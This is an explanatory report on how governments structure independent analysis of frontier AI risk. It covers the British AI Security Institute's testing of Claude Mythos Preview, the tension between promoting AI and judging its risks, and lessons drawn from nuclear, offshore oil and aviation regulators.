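# How governments organise independent analysis of frontier AI risk

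## What government analysis of frontier AI risk consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these systems write software, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a terrorist make a weapon, and some experts fear that people could lose control of the systems. In government analysis of frontier AI risk, public officials work out what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how likely that harm is, and report this to the people who govern. A risk-analysis unit is a group of officials who do this work, such as an institute inside a ministry, a team in an intelligence agency or the staff of a national council.

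The oldest such units date from November 2023, when the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026.

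Councils and security agencies also do part of this analysis. A council is a group of senior officials, with a small staff, that coordinates departments for a president or prime minister. In October 2026, President Donald Trump created one, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The following month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency, know how hostile states and criminals operate and do much of their work in secret.

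The word "Super" in those American names comes from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers the same technology, because the order adopts the existing statutory definition, according to the text that Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. Earlier statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, as Mondaq noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The new term is easy to misread because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.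 The text below therefore uses "AI" for everything that American officials now call SI.

### Analysis, regulation, research and decision

A regulator can make rules and punish companies that break them, while an analyst cannot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the British institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. One body can do both jobs. The European Union's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand documents from their makers and fine those companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

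Analysis overlaps more with scientific research than with regulation, and AISI does both analysis and research. A researcher might spend two years studying why tests so often underestimate what a model can do, while an analyst has to say what one particular model can do before its developer releases it, using whatever methods exist at the time.

The political decision comes after the analysis and involves matters on which a testing team has no special authority, such as economic growth, public spending and relations with allies. AISI has mostly kept to analysis. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 presents measurements of what models can do and is "not intended to make policy recommendations", as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put it in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Leaders can draw opposite conclusions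 about the same technology. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI safety in 2027, whereas Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### From a model to a decision in six steps

Officials obtain access to a model, test it, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, write advice, publish or classify that advice, and pass it to a decision-maker. AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 went through all six steps. Anthropic, the American company that built the model, claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's developers. Such a tool can help defenders repair flaws or help attackers exploit them.

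**Access.** Anthropic let AISI test the model while withholding it from the public, City AM reported in *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. No British law required the company to do so. Pre-release access, a government's chance to test a model before the developer releases it, also depends on voluntary agreements in the United States. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give the American testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to discuss one.

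**Testing.** AISI used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt an attack without hurting anyone. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Three successes in only ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

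By mid-May, Mythos Preview had succeeded in six out of ten attempts on the same range and had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three out of ten, Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). On a separate set of shorter tasks, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time, even on the longest tasks and with a cap on how much text they could process. Analysts cannot use a test that every new model passes to measure how much stronger the latest one is.

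**Judging likelihood and severity.** A test result describes an ability, which is only one part of a risk. To estimate the harm from a model that finds software flaws, an analyst has to ask who will get hold of it, how many of them will attempt an attack, how often the attack will succeed against real defences, and how much harm each success will do to the victim. The range gave limited evidence about the third question and none about the others. AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Who would get hold of the model depended mostly on Anthropic, which had restricted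 access to selected technology companies so that they could repair their products first. AISI expected other models with similar abilities to follow, so Anthropic's restriction could only delay wider access to those abilities.

**Advice.** AISI recommended that organisations take ordinary precautions: regular security updates, strict control over who can log in to what, careful configuration and full logging. It also suggested that they consider using AI for their own defence. Advice to a head of government has to convey how sure the analysts are. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), who direct AISI, gave Burnham the institute's view on AI systems that help to build their successors. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that he read a passage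 from the letter to a parliamentary committee. It said that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A prime minister can use such a statement, provided that he keeps the words about uncertainty when he repeats it, as Burnham did.

**Publishing or classifying.** Governments have to choose whether to publish their findings or keep them secret. AISI published its Mythos findings, including caveats, within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers do the same, and some tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. But secrecy leaves hospitals and small firms unaware of a danger they could have reduced. The American agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified settings, where the public may never learn the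 result.

**Decision.** On 15 April Liz Kendall, a cabinet minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders. She cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and urged company boards to discuss cyber risk themselves instead of leaving it to their IT staff. The Bank of England, the Treasury and other financial authorities planned a meeting about the model. The most important decision, whether to release Mythos Preview to the public, was always Anthropic's.

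Findings can lose precision as they pass from analysts to ministers. In its account of Kendall's letter, Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* gives AISI's estimate as a doubling of "frontier model capabilities" every four months. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The numbers differ only slightly, but the later version is much broader because it covers capabilities in general rather than one kind of task.

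### Promoting agencies and three kinds of independence

A promoting agency is a public body with a duty to increase the development, sale or use of AI. The term does not imply that its officials are dishonest. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then included AISI, met this definition in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the department announced AISI's new name, promised to drive the uptake of AI across the economy and reported a growth agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The US Commerce Department made promotion one of the testing centre's own tasks. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre was to evaluate AI systems for national security risks and also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign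 governments.

Insulation is the set of rules and practices that stop bodies with an interest in an analysis's result from shaping it. A unit needs different protections against agencies that promote AI, AI companies and elected leaders. Independence from promoting agencies means that nobody whose job is to promote AI can edit the findings or punish the people who reach them. Independence from AI companies requires public money, staff who do not expect favours from the firms they test, and a way to get access to models even when their makers would rather not give it. Independence from elected leaders is harder to define because voters choose them to set priorities. A government may properly decide which risks its analysts study, but it damages the analysis if it dictates their findings or suppresses the awkward ones.

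A unit can have one of these freedoms without the others. AISI is publicly funded, and its founders promised evaluations free of commercial pressure, but it depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, which shows that access continued but varied between companies.

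Ministers have shaped what AISI studies. In 2023 its four priorities for testing included effects on society such as biased outputs and discrimination. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the institute, and that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Kyle may well have been right about the staff, but he was a politician announcing the limits of their work.

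No ministry or president directs private evaluation firms, but AI companies can restrict their access or drop them, as the Associated Press observed in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A cybersecurity agency has no duty to promote AI and does not need to please the companies, but it answers to the government of the day.

A reform can also strengthen one protection at the expense of another. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would give a department that promotes American AI less control over the analysts, but it would bring them closer to the president. Even the gain in independence is doubtful, because the White House also promotes AI. Trump opened his June 2026 executive order,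 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by praising the industry and refusing to stifle it with burdensome regulation.

### Formal and actual independence

A unit's formal independence is its statutory protection from interference, such as a fixed term for its head, a separate budget or a right to publish. Its actual independence is how free it is from interference in practice, with or without that protection.

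Political scientists measure formal independence by scoring statutes. Fabrizio Gilardi built one of the best-known indices in 2002 for European regulators. It has five headings: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its own money and organisation, and its powers to regulate. Each heading contains questions that the law can answer, such as who appoints the head, for how long, and on what grounds the head can be dismissed. A long fixed term scores near 1, and service at a minister's pleasure scores near 0. The agency's overall score is the average of these marks.

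The method makes agencies in different countries comparable, and anyone can check the coding against the statute. It only partly suits risk-analysis units, because an advisory unit has no regulatory powers and so loses marks under the fifth heading, however well the law protects its findings. A larger problem is that statutes do not record informal contact, such as telephone calls. To study independence in practice, researchers have to ask officials and the people who deal with them, and the answers often differ from the law. Martino Maggetti compared regulators in western Europe in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

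The Associated Press describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told its reporter that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen without a change in the law.

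AISI began inside a ministry, without its own statute, and would have scored low on most of Gilardi's headings. Its directors nevertheless told the prime minister in November 2026 that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The prime minister's office published the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) on 30 November, the day after it was dated. The letter is some evidence, though weak, of actual independence. Burnham had asked for it to be published, and it supported the international agreement he wanted, so it reveals little about what would happen to a finding he disliked.

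## Why one agency struggles to promote a technology and judge its risks

Officials can soften a finding without anyone ordering them to. If an agency's budget and its leaders' careers depend on how fast an industry grows, the staff can work out which findings will be unwelcome. Economists who study multitask incentives find that people with several tasks tend to concentrate on the ones where their superiors can measure success and neglect the rest. Governments have acted on a rougher version of this idea for decades, usually after an accident, by taking safety work away from agencies that also promoted the industry.

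### Measured work displaces unmeasured work

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute about schoolteachers. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

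In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the result of each task and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on those measures. The worker tires according to the total attention given, whatever the task, and so will work on two tasks at once only if an extra hour earns the same on both. Write *a* and *b* for the two bonus rates, and *m* and *n* for the amounts by which an extra hour raises each measured result. The worker then attends to both tasks only if

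*a* × *m* = *b* × *n*.

If nobody can measure the second task, *n* is zero and so is the right-hand side. Any bonus on the first task then draws the worker away from the second. An employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a flat wage and rely on the work people do without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker all the easy-to-measure tasks, with strong rewards, and the other all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. The employer can then reward output generously without damaging the hard-to-measure work. They warned that employers can regroup tasks less freely than in their model, since some jobs, such as producing goods and maintaining their quality, cannot always be separated.

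Legislatures and presidents can reward or punish an agency even though civil servants rarely earn bonuses. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), an article on American federal agencies, lists their tools as budgets, powers, unpleasant hearings and the removal of political appointees. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with its main goal. His main example is the US Forest Service, which critics accused of putting timber production ahead of its other duties. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are often hard even to find. Biber stresses that this neglect can occur even when officials sincerely share the legislature's aims, so it does not require capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees.

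Officials also care about their reputations, because a good one leads to the next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modelled agencies whose staff work mainly for this reason, and found that having several missions weakens their incentives. Incentives weaken further when outsiders cannot tell which mission the officials are pursuing. An agency's head can then excuse a neglected safety study by pointing to the growth figures, or poor growth by pointing to safety. Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, sums up the result as "grasp all, lose all". He adds that an agency given a new mission without new money may take resources from its old one, especially if the new mission matters to politicians who influence its leaders' careers.

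Success in promoting AI is easier to measure than success in judging its risks. A minister can announce a data centre and give its cost and the number of jobs on the same day. An analyst whose warning prevented an attack on a hospital has nothing comparable to announce, because the attack never happened and nobody can prove that it would have.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, an analyst finds that a new model has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 500, in any unit of loss. The government could prevent the harm by securing a delay in the model's release, but this would cause a loss of 20 in sales and postponed benefits. The expected harm is 10% of 500, or 50, which is greater than 20, so society should accept the delay.

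An official in a promoting agency, by contrast, bears the full consequences of a delay, because the company complains and the minister misses a growth target. Most of the harm would fall on other people, perhaps years later, and the official would bear only a tenth of it. The official therefore weighs 5 for the harm against 20 for the delay and stays silent, even though nobody has lied or taken a bribe.

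If the chance of harm is instead 2%, the expected harm falls to 10. Preventing it would cost 20, so society should accept the risk. An analyst in a separate safety body, who bears a tenth of the harm and none of the cost of delay, still urges delay because it reduces their expected harm by 1 and costs them nothing.

| Chance of harm | Society compares | Promoting official compares | Analyst who bears no delay cost compares |
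|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 with 20: release | 1 with 20: release | 1 with 0: delay |
| 10% | 50 with 20: delay | 5 with 20: release | 5 with 0: delay |
| 50% | 250 with 20: delay | 25 with 20: delay | 25 with 0: delay |

With these numbers, society should accept the delay whenever the chance of harm is above 4%, since 4% of 500 is 20. The promoting official speaks up only when the chance is above 40%, while the analyst asks for delay at any chance above zero. A promoting agency would therefore still report an obvious and enormous danger, but it would be most likely to withhold warnings about moderate risks, between 4% and 40%.

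Real estimates are also much less exact than these. If the evidence supports any chance of harm from 2% to 10%, an honest person could argue for release or for delay, and an official's interests can determine the choice without the official noticing. The example also assumes that delay removes the danger completely. If it removed only a quarter of the danger, then even at a 10% chance of harm society would gain 12.5 from the delay and lose 20, so it should release the model.

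### Separating the analysis from the decision

Giving the cautious analyst the power to stop a release would replace one error with another. The analyst should estimate the chance and size of the harm, and someone who answers for both the harm and the delay should make the decision. If the analyst puts the expected harm at 10 and the promoting agency puts the loss from delay at 20, that person can allow the release. The promoting agency can argue that delay would be expensive, but it should not be able to change the estimate of the harm.

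Economists have made a related case for advocacy inside government. Recalling his 1999 work with Dewatripont, Tirole says that separate agencies that each promote one cause may work better than one agency with several missions, even though a single agency can more easily settle conflicts between its aims. He adds that the separate agencies need a referee, such as a prime minister who decides between the economy ministry and a ministry that wants to spend money.

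This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, an analyst who wants delay can report a 5% chance when the evidence supports 2%, which is enough to change the decision in the example. A second team can check the estimate, and over time governments can compare an analyst's predictions with events, although rare disasters provide few events to compare. Second, the referee may also be biased. A prime minister with an election next year feels the drawbacks of delay at once, while any harm from going ahead may come under a successor. An independent estimate may not change that prime minister's decision, but it makes it impossible to claim later that nobody gave a warning.

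A government can also leave the decision with the promoting agency and let another agency intervene. Biber describes a range of such arrangements. In the weakest, the second agency can only comment, and its influence depends on persuasion and political pressure. In the strongest, it can block a project. American agencies, for example, must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their actions do not drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this requirement. Stronger arrangements protect the neglected goal better but bring more lawsuits and delay. AISI and CAISSI are at the weak end of the range because they can advise but cannot block a release.

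### Nuclear power

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation on regulators that also have other jobs, reports that critics increasingly alleged during the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

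The regulator opened in January 1975. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Much of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and kept their habits.

A regulator with no duty to promote can also give too much weight to the cost of delay. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but managers let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general found that managers had acted largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. In terms of the example,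 the agency gave weight to the company's 20 when it was supposed to consider only the 50. Neither episode proves that the split was useless, because nobody can know how the old commission would have behaved in 1979 or 2001.

The American regulator later took on promotional aims again, without any merger. In July 2024 President Joe Biden signed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, issued in January 2025, describes the commission's work as enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Supporters had a serious argument, which corresponds to the 2% case above. A regulator held responsible only for accidents has no reason to consider the clean electricity lost when a reactor is not built.

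Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June he dismissed a commissioner. A missed deadline is easy to notice but a slightly less thorough safety review is very hard to detect, so the multitask argument implies that the commission will put meeting the deadline ahead of thoroughness when the two conflict. The accident record cannot yet confirm or refute this, because reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare.

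In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, critics argued that being part of the ministry had made the regulator unwilling to challenge the industry. Carrigan records that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, called for the agency to be separated from the ministry, and that by August the government had announced a new agency under the environment ministry. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened that September.

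The Authority has been stricter than its predecessor. It issued tougher standards in 2013, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because an active fault might lie beneath it. The move out of the industry ministry is probably part of the reason, but Japan had also rewritten its safety rules and the public had turned against nuclear power. The industry ministry has since recovered some influence. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate out of the law that the regulator enforces and into an electricity law that the ministry administers. One of the Authority's five commissioners had voted against the change.

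### Offshore oil

The US Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). A month after the accident the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced that he would break it up. The department opened a separate revenue office in October 2010 and split leasing from safety regulation a year later.

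Many observers partly blamed the agency. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) criticised both the agency and the oil company BP for failing to restrain BP's approach to drilling. The agency also fits the theory, because it could count its revenue to the dollar but not the blowouts that a strict inspector had prevented.

Carrigan tested this explanation with data on a broad set of federal agencies and found that regulators with other important functions performed worse than other agencies. This is better evidence than a handful of famous accidents because it includes agencies with mixed duties that never made the news. But it does not prove that mixing duties caused the poor performance. Congress may give mixed duties to an agency because the work is unusually difficult, and that agency might have struggled under any structure.

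His detailed study of the Minerals Management Service led him to doubt that splitting an agency is always the remedy. Tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination, which is harder across separate agencies. An agency can reduce the conflict by separating the staff who do each task, but it then loses some of the benefit of having them together. The Minerals Management Service had already separated its revenue collectors, most of whom worked from Colorado under their own associate director, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast.

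Carrigan also argues that politicians and the public can shape what an agency puts first. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about the spill, makes a similar point about the Deepwater Horizon permit, saying that the agency sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If so, breaking up the agency did not remove the main source of pressure.

The objection is stronger for revenue than for leasing. Distance separated the revenue collectors from the inspectors, but the officials who leased the seabed and those who regulated drilling on it belonged to the same programme and reported to the same associate director. Salazar's reform also dealt with that conflict, but it did not quickly produce a strong regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that a later restructuring of the new safety bureau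 had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In *Structured to Fail?*, the book that followed the dissertation, Carrigan (2017) uses the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima to challenge the common view that competing missions explain such failures.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as to keep it safe. In 1988 accident investigators, who work for a separate board, urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in one type of airliner cargo hold. The FAA refused because it judged the cost too high. In May 1996 a fire in a hold of that type brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Outsiders could not tell from the refusal whether the FAA had weighed the full harm to passengers or only a fraction of it. An agency without a duty to promote air travel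 could have made the same calculation, but the public would have had less reason to distrust it.

That October, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and cut back its promotional duty, though by less than the reform's reputation suggests. Biber quotes the law as it stood in 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". Congress had inserted the words "safety of" and left the rest of the instruction in place. Thirteen years after the reform, Biber still cited the FAA as an example of an agency with two conflicting goals.

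In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and a House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Congress had encouraged this delegation for years because it made certification faster and cheaper. The 1996 amendment, which removed "promoting" civil aeronautics from the FAA's statutory duties, did not reduce the agency's dependence on the manufacturer's engineers.

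Even so, American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. One reason is that safety and promotion conflict less in aviation than in many industries. Crashes are widely reported, independent investigators publish their causes, and frightened passengers stop buying tickets. This fits Biber's distinction between goals that help each other and goals that compete. An agency can do well at two goals when success at one makes the other easier.

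### From safety regulators to AI analysts

Some kinds of AI safety also help sales. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' data, so an agency that wants banks to adopt AI has good reason to test for leaks. It has much less reason to test whether the model could help someone attack a hospital, because the harm would not fall on the bank. An agency that promotes AI may therefore study reliability well but neglect catastrophic misuse, and its work on reliability may make that neglect harder to notice.

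The agencies in these cases all made rules and issued licences or permits, whereas AISI and CAISSI do neither. When a weak nuclear regulator approves a reactor it should have refused, the approval is public, so journalists and courts can examine it. Outsiders may never learn that a weak analysis unit left out a paragraph, chose an easier test or finished its report after the model went on sale. A long period without scandal is therefore poor evidence that a ministry that promotes AI leaves its analysts alone.

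AISI's public warning about Claude Mythos Preview is a partial counter-example, but the government had little to lose from it. Anthropic was already withholding the model, and AISI did not ask anyone to delay a release or give up an investment. A finding that threatened a major investment in Britain would be a harder test.

The risk of severe harm from AI is also harder to measure than the risk of a plane crash. Airlines make millions of flights a year, and nuclear regulators can study faults that nearly led to accidents, but analysts have no comparable record from which to calculate how often AI catastrophes happen. This strengthens the case for separating the analysts from the promoters, since the multitask problem is worst when one goal is very hard to measure. It also makes an independent unit harder to check, because analysts could exaggerate a danger for years and few events would prove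 them wrong.

Separating promotion from risk analysis also creates practical problems. Biber points out that it would be silly to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land to different agencies, because another agency would then have to settle their disputes and would face the same conflicting goals. AI analysts need technical staff, computing power and regular contact with the companies, and a ministry that promotes the industry may already have all of these. If the analysts work outside that ministry, the cabinet or the head of government has to reconcile their advice with the ministry's.

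Reorganisation also takes time. The Interior Department took 17 months to break up the Minerals Management Service, and Japan's new regulator opened 18 months after Fukushima. If AISI's estimate from February 2026 holds, the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete would double three or four times in such a period. A ministry can act much sooner by changing its own rules to forbid officials who promote the technology from editing findings about its risks, although the next minister can reverse the change just as quickly.

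## Where the analysts sit: ministry, head of government's office or separate body

Where a government puts its analysts determines which minister can protect their findings from promoters of AI, or stop protecting them. Most risk-analysis units are in a ministry. Some are in or near the office of the head of government, and a few belong to a body with its own management, such as a university.

### What placement changes

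Suppose analysts find that a new model could help a criminal shut down a water company, while the model's developer is negotiating with the government over a large data centre.

If the analysts work in the ministry handling the negotiation, the same minister receives their findings and news of the talks. She also decides which dangers they study, and the prime minister judges her partly by the investment she brings in. Her policy officials and press office, some of whom are working on the data centre, normally see a draft before publication. If they object to a sentence, the dispute goes up to the first manager in charge of both teams, and people outside the ministry may never learn of it.

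If the analysts work in the interior ministry, the same objection becomes a disagreement between two ministers. In Britain they would have to settle it by correspondence or in a cabinet committee, which leaves a written record and gives the prime minister a chance to hear both sides. The interior minister's own targets probably concern crime and terrorism, so she would take a close interest in the water company and less in, for example, the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

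Analysts in the prime minister's office have close access to the person who decides, but political staff may start to weigh growth against safety before the analysts have finished. The office also has to respond to each week's events, so its staff may pull analysts off a long study to write a briefing for the next morning.

A separate body can approve its own reports and show ministers drafts only for them to correct factual errors. This protects the findings, but the analysts hear less about what the government is planning, need special arrangements to see secret intelligence, and are easier to ignore. The government usually still funds the body.

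For any of these arrangements, it is useful to know the rank of the most junior person with authority over both the analysts and the promoters. A middle manager with that authority can settle the argument about the water company in an afternoon, but if only the prime minister has it, the promoters need a much better reason to raise the matter.

### The British institute inside a ministry

AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, had a mixed mandate. It was given an initial £100 million, and in June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and his team was to lead safety research while "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of AI, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled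 the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines with unusual freedom from normal procedure.

The team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. Its first progress report called it a start-up inside government (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), but it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's top civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury applied its normal controls. When Hogarth arrived, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

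Hogarth built the team so quickly partly because he had the prime minister's support. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board. The Taskforce's budget and staff belonged to a ministry, but it had close links to the centre of government, the offices that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet.

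In November 2023 Sunak's government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its job to research and testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained at the time that two other parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with the department's policy teams. Britain's AI analysts were therefore separate from the officials promoting AI from the institute's start, though both groups worked for the same secretary of state.

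The separation weakened in August 2025, when Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists AI opportunities and the AI Security Institute as the two areas under him. A director general is a civil servant two steps below the secretary of state, so a disagreement between analysts and promoters no longer had to reach a minister. Ilott knew AISI's work better than almost anyone and may have defended it well, but the arrangement would have worked differently under a successor from the promotional side.

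Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in the same month. She was to divide her time between Downing Street and the institute and report to both the prime minister and the secretary of state, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Her new duties included helping Britain to "unlock the benefits" of AI and supporting economic growth. She was therefore helping to direct the tests while advising on how to make the most of the technology, but the prime minister could also hear about the tests from someone who understood them.

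### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs digital services for the state, went to the culture department. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out these moves.

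Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and put a new AI Taskforce inside it. This Taskforce has a very different job from Hogarth's. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI across the public sector. Its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The remit does not include assessing risk, so the Taskforce is a promoting agency.

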